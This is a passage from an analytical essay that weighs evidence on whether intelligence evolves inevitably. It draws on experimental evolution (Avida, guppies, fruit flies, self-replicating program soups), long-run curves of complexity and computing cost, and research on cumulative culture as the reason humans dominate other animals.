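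Eating citrate takes no intelligence. The experiment models how a new ability arises, so it applies to intelligence only if intelligence arises in a similar way.

### Rewards along the way

Computer programs evolve faster than bacteria, and researchers can inspect every ancestor. In Avida, a software platform for such experiments, each program copies itself with occasional errors and competes with others for running time. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to find out how a complicated ability can evolve from nothing.

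Every population started with 3,600 copies of a program that was 50 instructions long and could only copy itself. A program earned extra running time for correctly performing a logic function on two 32-bit input strings. Nine functions earned this reward, and harder ones earned more. The hardest, called EQU, outputs a 1 wherever the two strings match and a 0 wherever they differ. Programs had only one basic logic operation, and to perform EQU they had to use it at least five times, along with other instructions, in the right order.

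The researchers then varied which of the nine functions earned a reward.

| Functions that earned running time | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row each tried about 21.5 million different programs, compared with 12.2 million where every function earned a reward. But when simpler functions earned nothing, selection didn't preserve them, so there was nothing to build EQU from. No particular simpler function was essential, since each was missing from the immediate parent of at least one of the 23 programs that first performed EQU.

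The routes to EQU were long and very different, with 51 to 721 generations in which the program changed. In the population researchers studied most closely, the mutation just before EQU destroyed a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. Reversing that mutation also removed EQU. The lineage that evolved EQU had gone through a step that selection would normally have eliminated, and only two programs ever carried that harmful version.

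Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had made their result more likely by rewarding the intermediate steps. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such rewards, because complex features evolve by modifying simpler ones that were already useful. That defends Darwin's theory, but the inevitability claim still depends on whether nature rewards every stage between a self-copying molecule and a mind, and in how many environments. The researchers chose the rewards in Avida, but nobody did so on Earth, where a missing reward could have held evolution up for a very long time.

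Even with every reward in place, 27 of the 50 populations hadn't evolved EQU when the experiment ended after roughly 16,000 generations. More of them might have evolved it with more time. But the 50 populations rewarded only for EQU were just as complex at the start, so a trend that depends on the other rewards isn't a tendency of complex systems in general.

### What a better brain costs

Many animals already have some intelligence, so researchers can study why they haven't evolved more without first explaining how it began. One answer is that brains use energy that an animal could use for something else. According to the expensive-tissue hypothesis, a species can evolve a larger brain only if other energy-intensive organs, such as the gut, use less energy.

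Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, tested this by breeding guppies for large or small brains. They set up three separate stocks descended from wild fish in Trinidad and split each into a large-brain line and a small-brain line. They had to kill a fish to weigh its brain, so they let pairs breed first, then used the parents' brain weights to choose which families' offspring would continue each line.

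After two generations, fish in the large-brained lines had brains about 9 percent bigger relative to body size. Large-brained females were better at learning to find food by telling two symbols from four. But guts were about 20 percent smaller in large-brained males and about 8 percent smaller in large-brained females, and the large-brained lines had 19 percent fewer offspring in their first brood.

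Two biologists, Susan Healy and Candy Rowe, doubted that the test showed better learning, and the guppy team answered them in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013). *A larger brain confers a benefit* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) reported that large-brained males were faster to learn the way through a maze to a female. By the fifth generation, the large- and small-brained lines differed by 15.4 percent in brain size and 11.9 percent in number of neurons. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reported a later test of 96 females from the seventh generation, on a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching. Brain size predicted how well they learned and remembered, but not whether they used a more efficient strategy, such as switching as soon as the old choice failed.

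In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Leslie Aiello, an anthropologist who co-proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, said she was wary of extending the conclusion beyond guppies because other species might meet the demands of their brains in other ways.

### Flies that learn where to lay

In the guppy experiment, people chose which fish would breed, so the fish could evolve larger brains even if they didn't benefit from them. Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, came closer to natural selection by creating conditions in which learning might be an advantage and letting the flies evolve in them.

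Each generation, the researchers gave 150 flies a choice of two jellies to lay eggs on, one made from orange juice and the other from pineapple. For the first three hours, one jelly contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid. The researchers then supplied fresh jellies without quinine. Three hours later they began collecting eggs, and they bred the next generation only from those laid on the fruit that had *not* been bitter. A fly could therefore leave more descendants by remembering which fruit to avoid. A fixed preference for orange or pineapple was no use, because the bitter fruit alternated each generation.

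At the start, the flies showed no sign of remembering. From about the fifteenth generation, the eight populations under this regime reliably laid more eggs on the right fruit. Their descendants learned after 45 minutes of exposure to a bitter fruit, while ordinary flies needed two to four hours. The selected flies still avoided that fruit three hours later, whereas ordinary flies had stopped avoiding it after two. The improvement also carried over to apple and tomato, which the flies had not encountered during selection. Eight control populations were kept the same way but without quinine, and their learning didn't improve.

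This is some of the best evidence that better learning can evolve quickly when it is useful. In *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003), Mery and Kawecki reported that it also came with a disadvantage for larvae. They put ten eggs from each line in a tube with ten eggs from a standard laboratory strain, and varied the amount of yeast for the larvae to eat. With plenty of yeast, larvae from the good learners and from the controls did equally well. With less than half as much, the good learners' larvae did significantly worse, whether or not they ever learned anything.

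*Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery, 2003) reported a separate drawback to using the ability: flies faced with a learning task every day laid fewer eggs than similar flies with nothing to learn. *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) reported a trade-off between learning and lifespan. Flies bred for learning lived 15 percent less long, and flies bred for long life were almost 40 percent worse at learning when young.

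Fast learning has smaller disadvantages in some species. *What are the costs of learning?* compared parasitic wasps bred for fast learning with ordinary ones and found no difference in lifespan, fat reserves or number of eggs. But the ability gradually declined when the researchers stopped selecting for it, which suggests a disadvantage too small for the other measurements to detect.

Costs like these mean that intelligence spreads only where it earns enough to cover them. Mery and Kawecki estimated that by generation 23, better learning gave their flies a 15 percent advantage under the experimental regime. Suppose that in some generations a fly has this advantage, and in the others it has nothing useful to learn and leaves 5 percent fewer offspring. Advantages and costs multiply from one generation to the next, so learning spreads only if

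1.15^f × 0.95^(1 − f) > 1

where f is the share of generations in which it helps. The condition holds when f is above about 27 percent. If the cost is 10 percent, learning has to help in more than 43 percent of generations. Below that, selection removes the ability, although it is just as clever as before.

Learning can improve through evolution even in a constant environment, as long as it brings some benefit. The usual view is that learning is an advantage in a changing environment, because an innate habit takes fewer resources when the right choice is always the same. But in one of Mery's further experiments, the environment stayed constant and the flies' learning still improved. Flies that haven't yet evolved the right innate preference gain something if they can learn it.

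This evidence weakens the idea of a general push towards intelligence. In *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, Kawecki suggests that such trade-offs may be one reason why fruit flies haven't evolved their full potential for learning, even though they had the necessary genetic variation and took only about 15 generations to use it in the laboratory. But the trade-offs don't rule out intelligence evolving repeatedly in environments that favour it. They also tell us little about local dominance, except that what a good learner can achieve may depend on how much yeast it ate as a larva.

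### From random programs to ones that copy themselves

Bacteria, Avida programs and flies can all reproduce before the experiment begins. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started with programs that could not reproduce. They filled a computer with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes, which they called a primordial soup. The computer repeatedly picked two strings, joined them end to end, ran the result as a program and separated them again. A running program could overwrite itself or its partner, but the experiment set no goal and gave no reward.

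The main series used a programming language called BFF, in which only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. Out of 1,000 soups, 40 percent came to consist largely of self-copying programs within 16,000 rounds. Only three in 1,000 did so within the first 128 rounds, so most of the replicators can't have been there from the start. Soups without random mutation reached the same state about as often, so mutation wasn't necessary. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other.

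Two years later, a Google team that again included Agüera y Arcas revised that explanation. The first experiments had detected replicators only after they had taken over. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector that could recognize a single replicator, and used it to compare the soup with programs generated at random.

| How the programs arose | Average number tested before the first replicator |
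|---|---|
| Pairs running together in a soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes in the proportions that the soup tends to write | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the number 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The number 64 helps because it is the length of a program, so a copy lands in the right place. To address the possible objection that generating whole programs afresh involves far more change than running a soup, Knierim and colleagues also tried altering only one byte in 200 at a time. With the best mixture of bytes, this took 1.9 million programs, still fewer than the soup took.

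Once a replicator appears, it can spread only if programs interact. When the researchers stopped programs in the soup from combining pieces that they had copied earlier, replicators still appeared but no longer took over. This weakens the soup as evidence for Agüera y Arcas's wider thesis that complexity grows by merging, at least for the first replicator. The team still thinks that recombination is powerful in living things, but no longer considers the soup a good model of it.

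*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) points out that the computer scientist John Koza had already found replicators by random search among programs in the language Lisp. Replicators may therefore be fairly easy to find by chance if the raw material contains enough of the right ingredients, although people had chosen those ingredients in the fastest searches.

### Languages where nothing happened

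The programming language in these experiments is analogous to a physical material, so the results also bear on the substrate claim. In one version of the language Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and almost every soup that used it changed state within 1,000 rounds. Replicators also appeared in soups that ran the machine code of the Z80, a real processor, and in a similar experiment with the Intel 8080.

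Self-replicators never appeared in SUBLEQ, a language with just one instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the researchers managed to write was 60 bytes long. They then designed a variant, RSUBLEQ4, in which a replicator needed only 25 bytes, but none appeared there either. Any particular string of 25 bytes turns up about once in 10^60 random attempts, so long replicators are likely to arise only if there are an enormous number of different ones or some way to build them gradually. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think length is an important part of the explanation but probably not all of it.

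Yet SUBLEQ can carry out any computation, and when the researchers put a replicator they had written into either soup, its copies often took over. So a replicator can run in all these languages, but whether one arises depends heavily on the language. Similarly, silicon can run a language model, but nobody expects one to form naturally in sand. This is compatible with the substrate claim, which is about growth once the process is under way. It is harder to reconcile with the view that combines that claim with inevitability and concludes that minds will emerge from almost any material.

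The successful soups also show that taking over a region doesn't require intelligence. A replicator with no model of anything may determine the contents of nearly every string in the soup within a few rounds of getting established.

### The experiment nobody has done

None of these experiments has produced general intelligence in a system that started without it. The guppies and flies could already learn, and selection made them better at it. The bacteria gained the ability to use a new food, the Avida programs to perform a fixed logic function, and the random programs to copy themselves. Replication and complexity may be necessary for intelligence to evolve, but a system can have both without being intelligent.

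A later Avida experiment got closer. In 2020 Anselmo Pontes and colleagues reported that some populations of programs that started out unable to learn had evolved the ability to learn which signals marked the turns in a trail of food. The ability evolved from scratch, but it was only one kind of learning, in a world built around one task.

The failures are only weak evidence against inevitability. Lenski's bacteria have evolved for more than 70,000 generations, but they live in a flask with no opponents to outwit, and a few decades is a tiny fraction of the time life on Earth took to produce a nervous system. A fairer test would start many separate populations of simple replicators in a world full of changing problems, give no direct reward for learning, and run long enough to see how many became good at solving problems they had never met. The Avida results suggest that most of them might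 get stuck wherever the next useful step is several mutations away and the steps in between bring no benefit.

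## What long-run curves of complexity and computing show

The supposed trajectory covers billions of years, but an experiment can run for only a few decades, so people who believe in the trajectory rely heavily on curves of great events, energy use, computing prices and economic output. A curve is evidence for a claim only if it would have looked different had the claim been false, which depends on what the curve plots and who chose the points.

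### Lists of great events

In *The Dragons of Eden* (1977), Carl Sagan scaled the history of the universe to a single year. The Big Bang comes on 1 January, the first humans appear at about 10:30 p.m. on 31 December, and everything since the first cities takes about 25 seconds. Sagan was trying to give readers a sense of time, but his "cosmic calendar" also seems to show acceleration.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) graphed that picture by plotting how long ago each major event happened against the time until the next one, with both scales rising in powers of ten. The points lie close to a straight line from the origin of life, two billion years before the next event on his list, to the personal computer, fourteen years before the World Wide Web. The graph is mainly relevant to the inevitability claim, because it seems to show one process speeding up from cells to software.

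But a list can produce this line even when nothing has sped up. Suppose one important thing has happened in a village every year for 1,024 years, and a chronicler with room for eleven entries records what happened 1,024 years ago, 512 years ago, 256 years ago and so on to last year. The gaps between entries shrink from 512 years to 256 to 128, and on Kurzweil's scales they form a perfectly straight line. A chronicler who chose events the same way in 1500 would have found acceleration leading up to 1500.

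Real lists also divide recent events more finely than older ones. Kurzweil gave the telephone, the computer and the personal computer separate entries, but put complex cells and multicellular organisms together in one. Many of his later biological events are also the origins of groups that include us, such as primates and hominids. An elephant's list would have different entries, which is the problem Lineweaver described.

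Kurzweil replied that the line didn't depend on his selection, because fifteen lists from different sources, including Sagan, the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History, showed the same trend. The physicist Theodore Modis, who had collected most of the lists, objected. Modis (2006) wrote in *The Singularity Myth* that one list consisted of his own guesses and that he had supplied the dates for another, which had come without any. The fifteenth was an average of thirteen of the others. Most of the lists also covered only the period their compilers studied. One contains only human ancestors and their relatives, so its entries cluster in the last few million years.

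About a dozen lists still remain, and they agree. Alexander Panov also compiled one independently of Kurzweil, and a simple formula fits it with a singularity around 2027. But their agreement is weak evidence, because every compiler could share the chronicler's habit.

A better check is to look for acceleration within a single list, over a period that the compiler had no special reason to treat unevenly. In the museum's list, the gaps from the Cambrian explosion to the extinction of the dinosaurs are 70, 40, 50, 160, 40, 50 and 75 million years, which shows no acceleration over almost half a billion years. Sagan's list has a different problem. Modis (2002) noticed in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that Sagan seems to have filled in his calendar one unit at a time. A day on the calendar is about 41 million years, and most of his gaps in the age of animals are about 40 million.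 A second is about 475 years, and nearly all his gaps in the last 5,000 years are 400 or 500. Much of the acceleration in Sagan's list therefore comes from switching from days to seconds.

The pace has not been constant, since technology has plainly changed more in the last ten thousand years than in the million before. But we can't tell from a list of milestones how much more it changed, or whether intelligence was responsible.

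### Forecasting the next milestone

Modis used the lists to argue *against* a Singularity. He grouped 302 dates into 28 milestones and assumed that all were equally important. He then defined importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one, so that

added complexity = importance / time to next milestone

Under this definition, complexity rises faster whenever the gaps get shorter. The graph can't be independent evidence that anything became more complex, because Modis measured only dates.

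He fitted two curves, an exponential and a logistic, which is a type of S-curve. On the exponential, each gap between milestones is about 47 percent of the last. The gaps after the internet in 1995 are 13.4 years, 6.3 and 3.0, and even infinitely many of them add up to only about 25 years. The exponential therefore predicted infinitely many milestones by about 2020. The logistic curve put the next milestone 38 years after the internet, around 2033. It fitted slightly better, but not by enough to establish which curve is right.

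By Modis's count, the exponential had failed by 2020. It required milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and in an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* he reported finding none, though a generous count might include the smartphone as the first. His own S-curve forecast didn't do well either. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) counts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than he had forecast.

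In that paper, Modis argues that complexity may now be at its peak, and expects another milestone around 2050 that adds less complexity than AI did. His table of fourteen milestones doesn't show a peak yet. The last five gaps between milestones are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, and no gap is longer than the one before it. The decline he predicts comes from the bell-shaped curve he chose to fit.

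### Energy per gram

In *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver* (2010), the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson proposed measuring complexity by the energy that flows through each gram of a system each second, which avoids ranking events by importance. For example, a human brain uses about 20 watts and weighs about 1.4 kilograms, which is about 14 watts per kilogram, or roughly 140,000 ergs per second per gram.

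In Chaisson's papers, stars and galaxies score between 0.01 and 100 on this scale, plants and animals between 1,000 and 100,000, and societies and machines at 100,000 or more. In his Stanford talk, Smart used more detailed figures from Chaisson's 2001 book *Cosmic Evolution*, and Chou wrote them down.

| System | Ergs per second per gram |
|---|---|
| Stars | 2 |
| Plants | 900 |
| Animals | 20,000 |
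| Human brains | 150,000 |
| Human culture | 500,000 |
| Jet engines | about 100 million |
| Pentium chips | about 100 billion |

A jet engine scores more than 600 times as high as a human brain on this measure, so the measure doesn't track intelligence. A one-kilogram, 3-kilowatt kettle scores 200 times as high as the brain. An improvement in design can even lower the score. If engineers redesign a chip to do the same work on half the power without changing its weight, its score halves. Science Musings (2000) accepted that the Pentium was less sentient than a brain but called it more complex "by Chaisson's definition".

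Chaisson offered a measure of complexity, so this is a problem only for people who use his curve as evidence about intelligence. Its advantage as evidence about complexity is that anyone can check the numbers. If complexity had not risen, newer systems should score no higher than older ones. But the result depends on which systems he plots. Lightning is older than any animal and would score far above a jet engine. Chaisson leaves it out because he plots organized structures. That is reasonable, but it means someone has to judge what is organized before measuring anything.

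He also doesn't treat the curve as a forecast. Chaisson (2013) calls evolution "a decidedly unpredictable subject" and offers only general trends.

### The price of a calculation

Kurzweil's computing curve is much better evidence than either of these. For his 2001 essay, he plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, after inflation, on 49 well-known machines from across the 20th century. The machines used five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The amount of computing $1,000 would buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2000.

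Kurzweil chose the machines, and famous ones may have been better than average. But speed and price are measurable, and the curve could have gone flat whenever a technology got old. It didn't, which supports a limited version of the substrate claim: computing kept getting cheaper as it moved from one kind of hardware to another. (As Chislenko warned, this doesn't show that computing power is the right thing to watch.)

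The curve also led to a forecast that we can now check. Kurzweil estimated that a brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection performs 200 calculations a second. That makes 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In their 2002 dialogue, More and Kurzweil discussed his forecast that $1,000 would buy this much computing around 2023. It came from a formula he had fitted to the 20th-century data:

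calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This gives less than one calculation a day for 1900 and 2.5 billion a second for 2000. It reaches 2 × 10^16 a second late in 2023.

The comparison depends heavily on what counts as a calculation. Kurzweil based his figures from 2000 onwards on the simple calculations that neural networks use, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. The closest match on today's chips is 8-bit arithmetic. The table compares his target with two Nvidia graphics cards at their launch prices, and with Colossus 2, the data centre in Memphis.

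| Hardware | Kind of calculation | Per second | Price | Per second per $1,000 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (October 2022) | 32-bit | 8.3 × 10^13 | $1,599 | 5.2 × 10^13 | 390-fold |
| RTX 4090 (October 2022) | 8-bit | 6.6 × 10^14 | $1,599 | 4.1 × 10^14 | 48-fold |
| RTX 5080 (January 2025) | 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^14 | $999 | 4.5 × 10^14 | 44-fold |
| Colossus 2 (2026) | 8-bit | 2.2 × 10^21 | $35.8 billion | 6.1 × 10^13 | 330-fold |

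Kurzweil's forecast was too high by a factor of about 50, even for the kind of calculation he had in mind. Nvidia counts the multiplication and addition needed for each connection as two operations, so counting each connection once doubles the shortfall. Adjusting for inflation reduces it, because $1,000 in 2000 was worth about $1,770 in 2023. With both adjustments, the RTX 4090 falls short by a factor of about 55. Colossus 2 does worse because its price includes buildings, networking and power equipment, which a buyer of a graphics card doesn't pay for.

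The gap has also been growing. Kurzweil's formula implied a more than fivefold improvement between the launches of the two cards, but the actual improvement was 9 percent. Two cards are a small sample, and launch prices depend on demand as well as engineering. Demand for AI chips was very high in those years. The effect of demand on prices is a reason for caution about the whole curve, because a price can stop falling while the technology is still improving.

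Kurzweil did better with supercomputers, which he expected to reach 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by 2010. The fastest supercomputer passed that figure in theoretical peak speed in 2012 and in measured speed in 2013, while doing far more demanding 64-bit arithmetic.

The factor-of-50 miss comes from a modest error in the growth rate. For 2002, the formula gives 8 billion calculations per second per $1,000. To reach the RTX 4090's 8-bit figure from there, computing power per dollar had to double about every 16 months, while Kurzweil's forecast required it to double about every 12. Over two decades, that difference compounds to roughly fortyfold. He was right that computing would become tens of thousands of times cheaper, which most people in 2002 would probably have found hard to believe.

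### Growth in modes

Economic output is the curve most relevant to local dominance. In 1998, Hanson suggested that the economy might switch to a faster mode of growth. He later fitted the whole history of world output as a series of exponential growth modes, each faster than the one before.

| Mode | Approximate time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years |
| Farming | 900 years |
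| Industry | 15 years |

Economic historians supplied most of the data points, and those for the earliest periods are little more than guesses about how many people were alive. If Hanson were wrong, the record might show a single steady rate of growth or one smooth acceleration. It clearly doesn't show a steady rate, but a smooth acceleration is much harder to rule out, and some economists see one in the same history.

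Growth sped up about 280-fold with farming and about another 60-fold with industry. Another jump of similar size would make world output double every three weeks to three months. Hanson extrapolated this from two jumps and presented it as only weak evidence.

The jumps are hard to explain if intelligence drives history. If people's brains stayed the same through both jumps, as Dick believed, the faster growth must have come from things that did change, such as the food supply, the number of people living close together, the use of coal and institutions.

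But a cause that stays constant can still be powerful. In the rectangle example, nobody can learn how length affects area by comparing rectangles of equal length. Hanson's modes show that other causes can speed up growth enormously while intelligence stays the same, but not what would happen if intelligence increased and the other causes stayed the same. Hanson thought machines able to replace human workers were a likely source of the next jump, which would be the first of the three shifts to involve a large change in intelligence.

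### How far to extend a curve

An S-curve far below its ceiling looks almost exactly like an exponential. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, worked out when the two separate. If growth has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher than the S-curve by

p / (1 − p)

An exponential curve and a logistic curve with the same early growth differ by about 1 percent when the logistic curve is at 1 percent of its ceiling. The exponential is 15 percent higher when the logistic curve is at 13 percent of its ceiling, and twice as high at the halfway point.

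This gives a rough rule for what we can infer from a good exponential fit. If measurements are accurate enough to reveal a 15 percent difference from the exponential and none has appeared, the ceiling is probably at least seven times the present level. If they could be wrong by a factor of two, growth might already be halfway to the ceiling undetected, with room for only one more doubling. Dates and rankings of ancient milestones are far less accurate than that, so even a close fit to them is very weak evidence of further growth.

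Modis also tried to predict where the ceilings are, which is much harder. His forecasts suggest that assuming every curve will bend soon is no safer than assuming none will. He expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 percent of the population within about ten years, although he thought a new wave of growth might follow. By 2024, about two-thirds of the world's people were online. He also expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow less than eightfold from its level around 2012. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor from 2022, has 80 billion transistors, about 26 times as many as the Intel processor he used as his latest example.

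A forecaster who knows the mechanism behind a trend can check whether it is still working. Chips kept improving because customers paid for the improvements, so anyone can watch sales, factory costs and research budgets for signs of a slowdown. Growth equations can't replace this check, because a small change in an assumed exponent can turn steady growth into an explosion. Nobody has identified a mechanism behind the path from cells to civilization that we could monitor in the same way. A smooth curve through the milestones on that path may justify looking for a common cause, but we can't infer from it that a second planet would follow the same path.

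## Why humans came to dominate other animals

People who believe in local dominance usually cite humans as their main example. Humans and their livestock make up about 96 percent of the world's mammals by weight, and the survival of most large wild animals now depends on what people do. Chimpanzees are closely related to us but have much smaller brains, and little depends on what they do. The obvious explanation for this difference is that humans are more intelligent.

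### A small difference with large effects

Bostrom starts *Superintelligence* from the idea that humans dominate other animals because we are more intelligent. Other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, "but we have cleverer brains", according to the summary in Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), and this is why the fate of the gorillas now depends more on us than on them. Bostrom thinks our advantage in general intelligence is modest, but that it led to language, technology and complex societies, and compounded as each generation built on the work of the last.

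Yudkowsky notes that human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, yet humans have landed on the Moon. He thinks most of the difference in ability comes from how the brain works. Natural selection can enlarge an organ fairly quickly, so if size had been enough, our ancestors would probably have developed our abilities much sooner.

He also argues that better thinking must have been useful enough to justify the energy it used as hominids evolved. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same work on less energy. If extra thinking brought little benefit, the saved energy would go to other organs and the brain would shrink. Hominid brains grew instead. This is good evidence that intelligence was useful, but it doesn't show what hominids used it for. An animal that lives by copying others also benefits from a bigger brain, because it can remember more of what they know.

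Yudkowsky recognizes that the credit is hard to divide, as in Lewontin's example of the mortar and the bricks. Humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and can tell each other things, and the more of our success we attribute to population size or writing, the less we can attribute to the individual brain. He imagines someone defending the brain's importance by replying that chimpanzees who could pass skills directly from one head to another would still never understand linear algebra, so there is "a joint causal dependency".

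### Knowledge that nobody could invent alone

The main rival explanation is cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich credits cumulative culture, rather than the "smartness" of individuals, with our dominance over other animals. Clarke and Heyes (2016) are sympathetic to his general view in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*.

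Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, ask readers to imagine being stranded on King William Island in the Canadian Arctic in November. The Inuit who lived there made clothes from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They burned seal fat in stone lamps because there were no trees. They also lacked good wood for bows, so they made short ones and lashed a web of sinew to the backs for more power. Boyd and colleagues doubt that any reader could work all this out before freezing to death.

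Ice trapped John Franklin's two ships off King William Island in 1846. Every man on the expedition eventually died, although they were as intelligent as the local Inuit and had two years to learn how to survive there. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903, learned from the Inuit how to make skin clothing and hunt seals, and survived. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Amundsen had six companions and Franklin had well over a hundred men to feed. The land might not have supported that many people even if they had been skilled hunters.

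The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better example. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older people who knew how to make things, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The group lost its kayaks, fishing spears and bows. People remembered these tools but couldn't recreate them, and for about 40 years they couldn't hunt caribou. Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them how to make the tools again. The Polar Inuit population, which had been falling, then rose. Nobody's brain had changed, so the tools were lost and recovered because the knowledge was, though the epidemic may also have affected the population in other ways.

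Copying saves people the effort of working things out, but Boyd and colleagues explain why that alone doesn't make a group better off. Suppose the right way to hunt yields 10 units of food and discovering it uses up 2, so a discoverer nets 8. When copiers are rare, they nearly always copy a discoverer and net almost 10, so copying spreads. But conditions change, and the more people copy each other, the more of them copy something out of date. Copying stops spreading when copiers are right only 80 percent of the time, because they then net 8 as well, and the group is no better off than before anyone copied.

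Culture raises the average only if it also helps the group produce better techniques. It can do so if people copy only when their own evidence is poor, if they start from the last generation's bow and improve it slightly, or if they copy whoever is most successful. Someone who copies the shape of a bow from one neighbour and the sinew lashing from another may end up with a better bow than either neighbour's, without inventing anything themselves.

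### The same tests for children and apes

If humans depend on culture, they should be especially good at learning from others. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tests included finding hidden rewards and comparing quantities. In the social learning test, an experimenter showed how to solve a simple but not obvious problem, and then the child or ape tried it. The "theory of mind" tests involved following someone's gaze and working out what they were trying to do.

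| Average share correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tests** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tests** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans don't simply have more general intelligence than apes, because then the children should have done better on every task. Chimpanzees were much better at using a stick to reach a reward (74 percent to 23 percent). But the children did better on the three causality tasks that involved judging before acting, and the researchers acknowledged that humans might be especially good at understanding hidden causes of all kinds, including other people's thoughts.

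The social learning score accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between children and chimpanzees on the social tests, but it is based on only three trials per participant, all with human demonstrators. De Waal, Boesch and colleagues (2008) objected that apes do learn by watching when the demonstrator is a familiar ape or a human they have bonded with, and that techniques have spread through whole groups this way. Herrmann and colleagues had cited earlier studies in which the partner's species made no significant difference.

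The equal scores on the physical tests are harder to interpret. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons. These monkeys have much smaller brains than apes but did about as well. Either a chimpanzee's larger brain adds little, or these tests don't measure what it adds. The chimpanzees were also mature, at ten years old on average, while the children were only two and a half, so their equal scores don't suggest that human physical reasoning is ordinary.

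### Tools on islands

If technology depends on shared knowledge, larger groups might be able to keep more of it. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific island societies around the time of early contact with Europeans. Hawaii, with 275,000 people, had 71 kinds of tool, and Malekula, with 1,100, had 13. Between those two societies, the number of kinds about doubles for each tenfold increase in population. Contact with other islands also seemed to matter. The science writer Matt Ridley points out that Yap, which traded widely, had 43 kinds, while remote Santa Cruz, with almost as many people, had 24. But the sample is small, and the Trobriand Islands had only 19 kinds despite having 8,000 people and plenty of contact.

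Henrich had proposed a mechanism in 2004. In his model, everyone in a generation tries to copy the most skilled person of the last. A typical copy falls short of the original by α. Copies vary, though, by an amount that depends on β, and the more people try, the better the luckiest copy is likely to be. With N learners, the best skill changes in each generation by an average of

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

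If α is 9 and β is 1, a group of 8,000 improves by about 0.56 per generation, and a group of 4,000 gets worse by about 0.13. The break-even point is about 4,550 people. So a group can slowly lose a difficult skill just because it is small, with no change in anyone's intelligence. But if children learn only from their own parents, they don't all copy the best person, and group size (N) drops out of the calculation.

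Henrich's example was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the Australian mainland more than 10,000 years ago and which had perhaps 4,000 people when Europeans arrived. In his account, Tasmanians gradually gave up bone tools, fitted clothing and fishing, and were left with one of the simplest toolkits known. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argued that the Tasmanian record doesn't fit the models. The islanders lost bone tools, but those tools were simple, and the islanders later made more complicated things, including canoes. According to Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), there are also no data showing that modern human behaviour first appeared while populations were growing. Read (2012), in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*,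 had already questioned the Pacific evidence.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that the critics had misunderstood the models and ignored much of the evidence. The disagreement is much smaller than the titles suggest, since Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Reply to Henrich et al*, answered that they had rejected only the use of population size to explain the archaeological record.

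Experiments have given conflicting results on whether larger groups are better at improving technology. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues found that larger groups playing a computer game were better at preserving and improving designs. In 2019 *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reported the opposite for paper planes. The planes flew further over the generations when people could study one earlier plane, but not when they could study two or four, possibly because they had too much to remember.

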